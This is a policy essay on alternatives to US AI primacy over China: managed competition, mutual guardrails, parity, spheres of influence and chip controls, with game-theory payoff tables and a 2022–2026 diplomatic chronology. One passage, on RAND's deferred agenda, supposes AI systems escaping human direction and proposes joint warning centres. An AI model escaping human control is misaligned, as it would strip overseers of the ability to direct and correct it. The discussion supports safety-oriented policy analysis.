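# Managed competition and accommodation with China as alternatives to American AI primacy

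## AI primacy, the restraint case against it, and the alternatives on offer

AI primacy is the goal of giving the United States a lead in advanced artificial intelligence large and lasting enough that it can set the terms for everyone else. American officials see China, the other leading power in the field, as the rival. Since 2022 Washington has pursued this lead partly by restricting China's access to the best computer chips and, more recently, by removing obstacles so that American companies can build faster.

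Critics of American AI primacy have proposed two broad alternatives. Managed competition would continue the rivalry at full strength in most fields, but with limits and lines of communication that both sides accept. Accommodation means conceding something a rival wants, such as status, market access or a sphere of influence, to make the relationship safer. Some of the critics belong to restraint, an older school of American foreign policy that doubts the country needs to dominate anyone, but many do not.

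### What supporters of primacy want

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an influential early statement of the aim in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". The essay is largely about the good that AI might do in medicine and economic development, but he was gloomier about politics. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) reports that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by its nature. He concluded that democracies must be able to "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world".

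His plan is called the entente strategy. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who attacks the idea in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), credits the name to Amodei and to RAND, an American research institute with close ties to the Pentagon. Under the plan, a coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, build more powerful models quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. This would give it a "clear advantage (even just a temporary one)", which it would use to achieve military superiority. Meanwhile, it would offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries in return for their support, much as the United States shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s under its Atoms for Peace programme. The remaining countries would become more isolated until their best option was to accept the same bargain and "give up competing with democracies".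 Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

So the lead could be short, provided it leads to a lasting settlement. *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace"* (North, 2025) quotes Amodei as writing that democracies may be able to "parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage". North doubts this, pointing out that Atoms for Peace left the nuclear stand-off in place and that hostile governments could do plenty of harm with second-rate AI.

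Amodei later restated the plan with more urgency in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Members of his coalition would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. Countries that are not natural allies could join if they met the coalition's standards, which include refusing to use AI for repression. In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* had specified the intended lead over Chinese developers as 12 to 24 months.

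The Trump administration's version is blunter. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI (reprinted with researchers' comments in the Center for a New American Security's *Noteworthy*, 2025). The plan says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits. In his preamble, quoted by Computer Weekly, Trump demands "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan pursues this through lighter regulation, more data centres and power stations, and exports of the American AI stack, which runs from chips and data centres to models and applications.

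Supporters of primacy disagree on this. Janet Egan, one of the CNAS commentators, contrasts the Biden administration's heavy reliance on restricting chips with Trump's promotion of American technology abroad. Amodei thinks it is a mistake to treat AI as a matter of trade policy at all. Egan's colleague Vivek Chilukuri says that foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies, and that public talk of "dominance" makes it harder to persuade them to build on American AI.

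According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas spread through American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: AI of roughly human ability was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever reached it first would hold a decisive lead, one that would let them disarm, coerce or permanently outpace their rivals. War on the Rocks calls people who think this way "sprinters", because they expect early productivity gains to lead to further gains.

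One can want a lead without believing in a finish line, however. Anthropic rejects the word "race" because it implies a finish line, and describes an ongoing contest in which it's still better to be ahead. The law professors Arbel and Tokson also deny that there is a finish line in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), but they conclude that racing isn't worthwhile because AI know-how leaks to competitors and rushing undermines safety work. The dispute is therefore over how long a leader can stay ahead and what it could do with that time.

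### Restraint and its application to AI

Restraint is a school of American grand strategy, the term for a state's overall theory of how to keep itself safe. Its members hold that the United States is already secure and should define its interests narrowly and rely less on force and dominance. Well-known advocates among Washington think tanks include the Quincy Institute, Defense Priorities and the Cato Institute. Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center, another think tank, places herself in the same broad camp. In her foreword to Ashford and Lee's *New Visions for Grand Strategy* (2025), she writes that its members tend to favour some military retrenchment, prioritising some regions over others, and a more modest list of American interests. They come from both parties, and she does not think any of the camps in the current debate is isolationist in the usual sense.

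The restraint case rests on defensive realism. Realists assume that no government stands above states, so each state must see to its own survival. Offensive realists infer that a state should gather as much power as it can, but defensive realists think this usually backfires. A neighbour cannot easily tell preparations for defence from preparations for attack, so it arms in reply and both end up less safe (the security dilemma). On this view, a state that already has enough security gains little by seeking more. The United States is already very secure, with two oceans, no strong enemy on its borders, and a nuclear arsenal that would make any attack on it suicidal. A rival's gains therefore matter only if they are big enough to endanger the American homeland.

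Erica Lonergan of Columbia University and Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) apply that test to AI in *AI and Grand Strategy*, a 2026 CSIS paper. They say much of the restraint literature has not explicitly made the connection, so their paper is partly a reconstruction of what restrainers ought to think.

They consider the United States safe, given nuclear deterrence and Russia's relative decline, and do not regard China's pursuit of AI dominance as an existential threat. They expect several centres of AI power in the coming decades and suggest AI may resemble nuclear weapons in this way. They would worry about a gap between the two countries only if an AI-powered China could threaten the integrity of the American homeland. They still think the United States should strive to lead the world in AI, but they deny that its survival depends on the result.

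Lonergan and Jensen expect AI to transform economic power in particular, which suits a school that already prefers civilian to military spending. By their figures, Amazon invested $100 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025, Google $85 billion and Meta $72 billion, each far more than most states spend on national security. They want Washington to concentrate on the domestic base: data, data centres, cheap energy, supply chains and permissive regulation.

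America cannot make everything at home, though. Firms in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan have chipmaking skills that are hard to move, and China controls 98 per cent of the world's gallium supply and processes 90 per cent of its rare earths. During a trade dispute, Beijing restricted exports of critical minerals and then backed down. Lonergan and Jensen say the episode shows the risk of an AI strategy built on trade coercion, and they suggest that a restrained Washington could use less punitive methods. It would also rely less on traditional alliances and more on loose partnerships among states, sovereign wealth funds and companies, and might use drones and software to run a smaller military.

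They acknowledge that this would cause friction. Restrainers who want more national autonomy have some sympathy for tariffs and limits on data flows, but AI companies need foreign markets, data and engineers.

The argument depends mostly on its premise about deterrence, which Lonergan and Jensen assert more than they defend. If Amodei is right about the marines and the swordsmen, oceans and missiles may offer little protection. Arbel and Tokson give the premise some support. They note that many American, Russian and Chinese nuclear systems are off the network and hard to disrupt by cyberattack, so even radically advanced AI might fail to neutralise a rival's deterrent. That seems right for present arsenals and AI, but it is much harder to say whether it would hold for systems that nobody has built.

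Taiwan also poses a problem for this argument, because a strict homeland test gives little reason to defend the island, while the economic half of the argument relies on chips made there. Restrainers of this sort will not always side with critics who fear an AI catastrophe. Lonergan and Jensen mention that danger in passing and recommend lighter regulation.

Some other essays in the Stimson collection address China directly. Ashford pairs Ali Wyne of the International Crisis Group with Michael Brenes of Yale, who both argue that competition with China should not be a goal of American policy and that cohabitation, even cooperation, might be possible. Their position is close to managed competition, though Brenes, whose essay is subtitled "Rejecting Competition", may go some way beyond it. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, who wrote the collection's essay on technology strategy,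 instead wants industrial partnerships that would let the United States compete with China on its own terms.

### Five proposals and what each gives up

The alternatives to primacy differ mainly in how much of it Washington would have to surrender.

- Managed competition gives up the freedom to compete by any means in every field. The United States goes on trying to win, and China has to accept the same limits.
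- Mutual guardrails give up particular options. A guardrail is a specific mutual limit or procedure meant to stop competition from turning into war or disaster, and a country can sign up to one while chasing a lead everywhere else.
- Accepting rough parity gives up the decisive lead itself. Washington would settle for a state in which neither country's AI is far enough ahead to threaten the other's basic security.
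- Separate spheres give up worldwide reach. Some countries would run on Chinese technology and follow Chinese rules, and the United States would stop treating each of them as a loss to reverse.
- Looser chip controls give up a tool, the main one Washington has for slowing Chinese AI down. It could loosen them alone, with or without anything from Beijing in return.

Guardrails are the easiest of these alternatives to combine with primacy. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and says they will go best when America has a large lead. Chip sales could serve either restraint or primacy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attacks the effort to slow Chinese developers and says the competition has impeded an international framework for safe AI, but a government seeking dominance might also sell chips to keep foreign customers dependent on American suppliers. Rough parity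 and separate spheres are harder to reconcile with primacy because each gives up part of it. The term accommodation fits these two best.

Many of the people behind these proposals are not restrainers. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who did most to popularise "managed strategic competition", wants a strong American presence in Asia. Colin Kahl was Under Secretary of Defense for Policy in the Biden administration, as the Carnegie Endowment notes. He argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the contest has no single finish line or victor, but he still wants to compete. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five AI races with China, including the races to bring AI into the economy and into national security agencies, and warn that reaching the frontier first won't be enough to win.

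*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr's RAND essay on the approach to AI far beyond human ability, proposes "mutual restraint", along with assurance and resilience, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Mazarr means limits that two rivals observe together, whereas a restrainer would have the United States do less whether or not China follows.

Others reach similar conclusions from the dangers both countries face. Knight and Singer, in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), point out that someone in either country could use AI to engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid, and that neither government gains from a race that makes this more likely. Pascal and Hwang had already called for a practical mix of competition and cooperation before the current AI boom, in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (2019).

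These differences of motive affect how firmly people hold their positions. Someone who accepts parity because a decisive lead looks unachievable has reason to reconsider if one becomes achievable, while a restrainer who thinks the country is safe without such a lead has much less reason to.

### Chronology, October 2022 to December 2026

The Biden administration imposed its first wave of chip export controls in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams 2025) dates the new era of US–China technology rivalry from these two events. Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace" in October 2024. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of worldwide rules on access to AI chips. Trump returned to office that month, and had rescinded the framework by the time the AI Action Plan appeared on 23 July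 2025. In October 2025 Phenomenal World (2025) described an abrupt change in his administration's chip export policy. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced a strategy for "military AI dominance" in January 2026, as Quaranto records. In April Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model strikingly good at finding software flaws, to selected partners, and on 14 May it published its case for a 12-to-24-month lead. Trump and Xi Jinping held three summits between May and November 2026. In September the administration made "Super Intelligence" its official name for all AI. By December 2026 Washington had loosened its chip controls and begun to tighten them again.

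## Managed strategic competition: limits on a rivalry that continues

Managed competition grew out of criticism of "strategic competition", the first Trump administration's name for its China policy. In *Competition Without Catastrophe*, Sullivan and Campbell (2019) agreed that the era of engagement with China was over, but said nobody had explained what the United States was competing for or what winning would mean. They feared a drift into competition for its own sake and then into confrontation.

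Kurt Campbell and Jake Sullivan proposed a steady state instead of a victory. The United States and China would coexist on terms that favoured the United States in military, economic and political affairs and in global governance. Sullivan later served as Biden's national security adviser, from 2021 to 2025, and Campbell became deputy secretary of state. The first wave of chip export controls began while Sullivan was in the White House, so he at least seems to have seen no conflict between coexisting with China and denying it the best chips.

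### Rudd's framework

In *Short of War* (2021), Rudd explained how managed strategic competition would work. He assumed that each government would try to tilt the balance of power its way and would alarm the other in doing so. The rules could therefore be few, and were mainly meant to prevent a war. In Axios' *Former Australian PM Kevin Rudd on U.S.-China "managed competition"* (2022), he said the two sides needed the rules "simply to avoid blowing each other's brains out by accident".

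The framework starts with hard limits on what each side may do. Neither would launch cyberattacks on the other's critical infrastructure. Washington would return to a strict "one China" policy and end high-level visits to Taipei, while Beijing would cut back its military exercises in the Taiwan Strait. Beijing would also stop building and arming islands in the South China Sea and respect free passage there. The United States and its allies would reduce their operations in those waters only after Beijing had taken these steps.

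Each president would appoint one trusted person to negotiate these limits in private and to handle violations, which Rudd expected to happen from time to time. *China and the U.S.*, an excerpt from his 2022 book *The Avoidable War*, suggested the American national security adviser and either the Communist Party's top foreign affairs official or a vice chairman of its military commission. After a cyberattack, for example, the two countries would take the matter to these people for clarification before escalating. Rudd's view of verification hardened between the essay, which borrowed Ronald Reagan's "trust but verify", and the book, which drops trust and relies entirely on each country's own means of monitoring the other.

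Outside the limits, the two countries would compete as hard as they liked over trade, investment, technology, ideology and influence. The book names semiconductors among the fields where both sides would accept full-blown competition as normal. A government could therefore follow Rudd's rules and keep its chip controls.

Finally, the two countries would cooperate where their interests aligned, such as on climate change, nuclear arms control and an agreement on acceptable military uses of AI. Rudd offered some tests of success for 2030: no military crisis over Taiwan, no debilitating cyberattack and, ideally, a convention banning various forms of robotic warfare.

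The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing The Avoidable War* calls the scheme "sketchily developed" and says the book treats it as an afterthought. The lack of detail is a serious problem for AI. Rudd classed chips as economics and robotic weapons as security, but the same data centre can train a customer-service model one month and a tool for breaking into power grids the next. His reliance on "verify" alone also works much better for islands and aircraft carriers, which satellites can photograph, than for software.

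### RAND's programme for technology

The most detailed attempt to extend the idea to technology is *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry*, by Michael Mazarr, Amanda Kerrigan and Benjamin Lenain. RAND published it in October 2025 and has since withdrawn it "for further review". In its *Publication Withdrawn* notice, RAND says it does this in "exceedingly rare cases", to uphold its research standards or for other reasons. It has posted no specific explanation on the report's page. The proposals therefore no longer carry RAND's endorsement, but the withdrawal alone is not evidence that they are wrong.

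The RAND report seems to propose only a modus vivendi, a way for two hostile powers to live together. The Japan Times read it that way, disagreeing with progressive commentators who, it said, saw a fundamental shift in American thinking when the report came out. RAND calls some Chinese conduct predatory, denies that the rivalry is a misunderstanding, and pairs every offer of reassurance with deterrence.

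The report builds on *Stabilizing Great-Power Rivalries* (Mazarr, Charap and colleagues, 2021), which studied what keeps rivals from fighting by examining rivalries from the past two centuries, including the one between Britain and Germany before 1914. The 2021 study found no statistical variable that reliably predicted which rivalries would end in war. It concluded, however, that in stable rivalries both sides accept a shared status quo and the relationship can recover from shocks. The 2025 report expands these two features into six principles.

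1. Officials on each side accept that they must live with the other, and that destroying it is not a feasible option.
2. Each side accepts the other's basic political legitimacy.
3. In each disputed field, the two work out rules that give their most vital interests some protection for a fixed period, such as three to five years.
4. Neither develops capabilities explicitly designed to undermine the other's deterrent and defences in ways that would put its homeland at existential risk.
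5. The two share some minimal idea of how world politics should work, such as fairly open trade and no direct conflict between nuclear powers.
6. Personal ties, communication links and crisis procedures help the relationship recover after a shock.

Specialists quoted in The Wire's *The Many Blunders of Trump's China Policy* thought the acceptance of legitimacy was the most significant of these principles. Washington would have to openly accept Communist Party rule, and Mike Gallagher and Matthew Pottinger, who want victory over the party, would refuse to do that. The fourth principle bears most on AI primacy, because it is hard to see how Amodei's coalition could pursue military superiority while promising not to undermine China's defences.

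RAND struggled to define stability in technology, where companies and governments constantly try to displace one another. It settled on competition without the extreme, mutually destructive tactics that would endanger the whole relationship. Examples of such tactics include a bid for decisive advantage with the stated purpose of coercing the other side, and a large-scale effort to undermine the other side's progress by force.

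The programme would start with Washington saying that it does not seek to slow China's general economic development and that it welcomes trade in many high-tech fields. Both governments would acknowledge that they are competing and commit to some restraint, including limits on the theft of intellectual property and on technology restrictions outside the most essential areas. Officials and outside experts would meet regularly to compare their views of the risks, with separate channels for AI and biotechnology.

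Both sides would back this up with deterrent warnings. Each would announce that it will respond immediately and proportionally to interference with its research labs, data centres or chip factories. It would treat the theft of a proprietary model's weights, the trained parameters that make the model work, in much the same way. It would threaten a disproportionate response to an attack carried out with AI or another emerging technology. These warnings would discourage preventive strikes on a rival's AI projects, and Mazarr has argued against such strikes elsewhere.

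The two countries would also promise each other to limit AI-enabled cyber operations in peacetime, to restrict research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and to keep AI out of nuclear command, formalising an understanding between Biden and Xi. RAND's cyber promise has some precedent, since in 2015 the Obama administration obtained limited and temporary changes in Chinese behaviour. A promise about AI would probably be harder to police than the 2015 one, because a model that searches software for flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers, and an outsider may not be able to tell whether it is being used for defence or attack.

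For scientific exchange, RAND suggests that governments complement the growing lists of forbidden technologies with a list of basic research fields that have little security value. Governments would encourage joint work in those fields for three or five years at a time.

Some ideas would have to wait until relations improve. The boldest of these deals with loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction. The two countries would study specific scenarios together, agree in advance how to respond, and perhaps set up a joint warning centre, with experts from third countries, to watch for dangerous AI events. RAND concedes that the agenda as a whole is more than either government would currently embrace.

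### Racing and holding back as two different games

Promises like these will last only if each government expects to do better by keeping them. In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) compare AI to a stag hunt. In Rousseau's parable, hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Babic and Wong contrast this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. The prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates, is closer to what supporters of primacy fear.

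Suppose the American and Chinese governments each choose between racing for a decisive lead and staying within agreed limits. This choice can be modeled as either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, with the American payoff listed first and higher numbers better.

| What the two governments do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
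| The United States races, China holds back | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| The United States holds back, China races | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The two games differ only in the payoff to a government that races while the other holds back, which is 4 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the stag hunt.

In the prisoner's dilemma, if China holds back, Washington gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, Washington gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and since Beijing's reasoning is the same, both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. Trusting China more doesn't change this. If *p* is the probability that China will hold back, Washington gets an average of 3*p* by holding back and 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, by racing, which is one point more whatever the value of *p*.

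In the stag hunt, the expected payoff from racing is only 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint yields 3*p*, which is higher when *p* is above one half. If hotlines, inspections and a record of kept promises can raise each side's confidence in the other's restraint above 50 per cent, both can move from a payoff of 1 to 3 without either giving up an advantage it would prefer.

How confident a government must be that the other side will hold back depends on how much it loses if it is wrong. If holding back while the other side races leaves it with minus 4 points instead of zero, the threshold rises from one half to five sixths. Someone who believes that AI could let one country disarm another will expect a much larger loss, and so could accept that AI is a stag hunt and still want to race.

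Assurance cannot fix a prisoner's dilemma, but penalties might. If a government loses more than one point for breaking an agreement, its payoff from racing alone falls below 3 and the game becomes a stag hunt. But the other side has to detect the violation, and with a penalty of 2 points, its chance of detecting it must be better than even. RAND's deterrent warnings fit this logic fairly well for sabotage, since the victim will usually notice a wrecked data centre. They do much less to deter a government from secretly training a more powerful model than it promised.

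Even in the stag hunt, governments can't fully rely on each other's promises. A government that intends to race gets 2 if the other holds back and 1 if both race, so it has a reason to promise restraint anyway. Actions can also be misread. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls a crisis simulation he helped organise in the 2010s. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines to reassure Beijing. The move alarmed the Chinese participants, who thought the carrier was now better placed to attack and harder to hit.

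Babic and Wong point out that one person's use of a model doesn't stop anyone else from using it, and that anybody can run the open models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. This is a good argument about AI as a product, but a weaker one about military power, where one side's gain is largely the other's loss. Which game fits the rivalry depends on the payoff for racing alone. If Amodei is right about what a lead could do, that payoff is high and the prisoner's dilemma fits. If Arbel and Tokson are right that know-how leaks and that rushing undermines safety work, it is low and the stag hunt fits.

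The answer probably varies by subject. Neither government gains much from being the only one to release a dangerous AI system, so preventing accidents looks like a stag hunt, while the search for a military edge looks more like a prisoner's dilemma. If so, RAND may be wrong to leave joint work on loss of control for later, since assurance could achieve the most there. But such work could require each side to reveal a good deal about its best systems, which is a reason for the delay.

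### What the framework asks of Washington and Beijing

Put together, the proposals of Rudd and RAND would require Washington to:

- reject absolute victory as a goal and accept the legitimacy of Communist Party rule
- confine technology restrictions to the most essential areas, and say that it isn't trying to hold back China's general development
- forgo technologies and doctrines that would put China's nuclear deterrent at risk
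- end high-level visits to Taipei and use its influence to keep Taiwan from raising tensions
- put up with China gaining some prestige from joint projects.

They would require Beijing to:

- curb the theft of intellectual property and keep its hackers out of American infrastructure
- keep military and political channels open during a crisis, which is when it tends to cut them
- scale down its exercises around Taiwan and stop expanding its islands in the South China Sea
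- give the same undertaking about the American nuclear deterrent
- accept hard American competition in chips and AI as normal.

Several of Washington's concessions are statements, which a later president could take back. RAND admits that they would not change Beijing's suspicions in the short term. Beijing would mostly have to change its conduct, including giving up some practices that are useful to it. The Chinese military has shown little interest in crisis procedures, apparently because it thinks they would make crises harder to exploit.

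The White House also cannot deliver everything on its list, because it does not control what members of Congress say about Taiwan, whether they go there, or what Taiwan's leaders do. Participants in RAND's workshop said that people in China often overestimate the White House's control over both groups and so mistake their provocations for official American policy.

### Whether the two sides mean the same thing by stability

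RAND advocates managed competition but also identified the main objection to it, which is that the American and Chinese governments have very different ideas of a stable status quo. On Taiwan, Washington's idea of stability is that things stay roughly as they are, while Beijing's is steady movement towards unification. In technology, Washington's idea of stability includes American leadership, which Beijing sees as a way of holding China down.

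The Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying, who wrote a paper for the RAND project, disputes part of this. He argues that American restrictions pushed China to seek self-reliance, and that it did not set out to displace the United States. In his account, China often settles for substitutes that are good enough to keep the country running under sanctions. Rudd, by contrast, wrote in 2021 that Beijing aimed to dominate all new technologies, including AI, by 2035. The difference matters for judging Chinese intentions, but even on Lu's account China wants parity in digital technology and so does not accept the status quo.

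After the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, both governments endorsed "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* compares their accounts. The White House associated the phrase with fairness, reciprocity and a list of deals, including Chinese purchases of aircraft and farm goods. Beijing associated it with respect for China's core interests and path of development, and with keeping competition within "proper limits". Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries, but the White House fact sheet did not mention it.

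China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave the official definition the next day, as Xinhua reported in *China's top diplomat expounds on new vision of China-U.S. relations* (2026). Cooperation would be the mainstay, competition would be moderate, differences would remain manageable, and the two countries would avoid conflict and war. Rudd's scheme, by contrast, treats competition as the normal condition, with cooperation wherever it proves possible. Liu says Beijing wants Washington to stop defining the relationship mainly as competition. Clarke (2026) adds that Beijing will probably count it as a win that Washington adopted its phrase, even if Washington has not accepted the substance.

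The summit created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, which the White House called the cornerstone of the agreement. Liu thinks regular contact through them could reduce miscalculation, but the trade board appears to cover only "non-sensitive goods", which would exclude AI and advanced chips. In October, Swaine, who supports the idea of constructive strategic stability, wrote that neither government had yet published a sequenced plan linking political assurances to restraint that the other side could verify.

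A darker interpretation is that Beijing sees stability as a pause. *Lost in Translation* (Garcia, 2026) examines a report that the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research arm of the Ministry of State Security, published on the day Trump arrived. The report describes the present as a "strategic stalemate", Mao's term for the second of three phases in a long war, when the weaker side builds strength for a counteroffensive. The institute's standing gives the report weight, but RAND cautions against inferring foreign policy from concepts meant for a domestic audience. Even if Beijing does believe it is in a stalemate, it has reason to follow the rules while the stalemate lasts.

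American advocates also have long-term hopes. Sullivan and Campbell wanted coexistence on favourable terms, and RAND argues that Cold War détente very likely hastened the Soviet crisis. If both sides expect their position to improve with time, a truce suits them both for now, but it will come under strain when one of them stops expecting this.

The objection most weakens RAND's fifth principle, the shared picture of world order, and any hope of agreeing on who should lead in AI. It weakens rules of conduct less, because Washington and Beijing can disagree completely about who should lead and still both prefer that nobody sabotages data centres. By the standard of Mazarr, Charap and their colleagues, a few such rules would not amount to a stable rivalry, because the two countries would still lack a shared status quo. The rules may still last longer than anything more ambitious, since a ban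 on sabotage makes sense to both countries whichever is ahead. A bargain that depends on the current gap between them could be out of date well before it expires, because three to five years is a long time in AI.

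## Mutual guardrails on military AI and AI incidents

A guardrail requires less of two rivals than any other alternative to AI primacy. Rough parity works only if each government believes the other won't suddenly try to gain a decisive lead, and separate spheres work only if each stays out of the other's. Even if Washington and Beijing assume the worst about each other's long-term aims, they can agree on a guardrail. They need only believe that a particular event, such as a war set off by a malfunctioning program, would be bad for both of them.

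Parity, separate spheres and freer trade in chips also need guardrails, because each would leave two nuclear-armed countries running powerful AI systems, some of which will fail. American primacy would do the same unless the lead became large enough to disarm China.

Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary and main American negotiator on AI, sees no conflict between guardrails and winning the AI race. In May 2026 he said that he did not think there would be talks if China were ahead, and that he expected to spread American practices and values to the world (The Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). By September he was warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Eleven days after Gonzalez's report, he proposed to Chinese officials a system for the two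 countries to warn each other about AI incidents.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, particularly its military uses. In the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the meeting's failure on the choice of delegates. Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted into politics and trade. This is an American account, but it fits the later pattern, in which the two governments have found it easier to agree to AI talks than to agree on their purpose.

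Six months later, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is still the most precise statement about military AI that both governments have publicly endorsed, but it is narrow. It covers the decision to use the weapons, not the software that detects an incoming attack or recommends a response. A leader with a few minutes to decide and only an AI system's warning to go on would still count as being in control under the Lima statement.

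MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the statement was not a formal agreement, and that neither country made its own restraint depend on the other's. Each government had already settled on the policy, and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump and Xi took up AI again in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said the leaders had "constructive exchanges" and agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent was more specific, describing a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Neither account mentioned limits on the two countries' military use of AI.

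The summit involved little military diplomacy, although Pete Hegseth was the first American defence secretary to accompany a president to China. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* notes that he chatted with his Chinese counterpart at a banquet but does not seem to have met him separately. The Chinese summary of the leaders' talks did call for better use of communication channels, including military ones.

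Trade negotiators then took up AI. On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within the regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

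Xi was in Washington by then, and the summit produced two parallel texts. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ slightly.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
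| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still called it AI. The differences are harmless in themselves. The White House's failure to define an incident is a larger problem. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

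The two governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A Chinese spokesman described the dialogue as part of the "strategic stability" that Beijing wants in the whole relationship, and said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide (Xinhua 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S*). The two governments can maintain a hotline despite this disagreement, but it might keep them from sustaining a larger set of rules.

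At the summit, both governments also promised to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. China's foreign ministry added that they would sign a memorandum on the subject, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press report. The promise does not mention AI, but it may matter as much for military AI as the summit's other result.

Meanwhile, Trump publicly rejected controls on AI. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States opposed any "globalist scheme" to control it. On the morning of his talks with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Hours later, Xi said beside him that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Roytburg (2026) concludes in *The U.S. and China are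 quietly talking AI guardrails* that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy don't fully match.

A government can promise to warn a rival about AI accidents without telling its own companies how to build their models. But it can pass on a warning only if the companies tell it what has gone wrong, and that is hard to guarantee without some regulation.

### Shenzhen and the missing November exchange

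The leaders met for the third time on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Xi again called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

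Bessent gave a much more specific account on CNBC the next day, but his wording varied. The versions quoted in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, would have very different effects.

- "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." Taken literally, this would cover an air-defence gun that fires at incoming missiles faster than its crew could react.
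- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This would exempt the gun, but someone would have to say which actions are major.
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." One officer could satisfy this by approving an operation at the start, and AI could then choose the targets for weeks.

Beijing does not appear to have confirmed any of these. Xi's remarks about human control are compatible with all three, but he had said much the same in September, when nobody reported a military agreement. Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the limit would work. Until a Chinese official repeats it, the claim of a Shenzhen agreement rests on a private conversation reported by an American minister, who had listed the agreement among the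 trip's major achievements.

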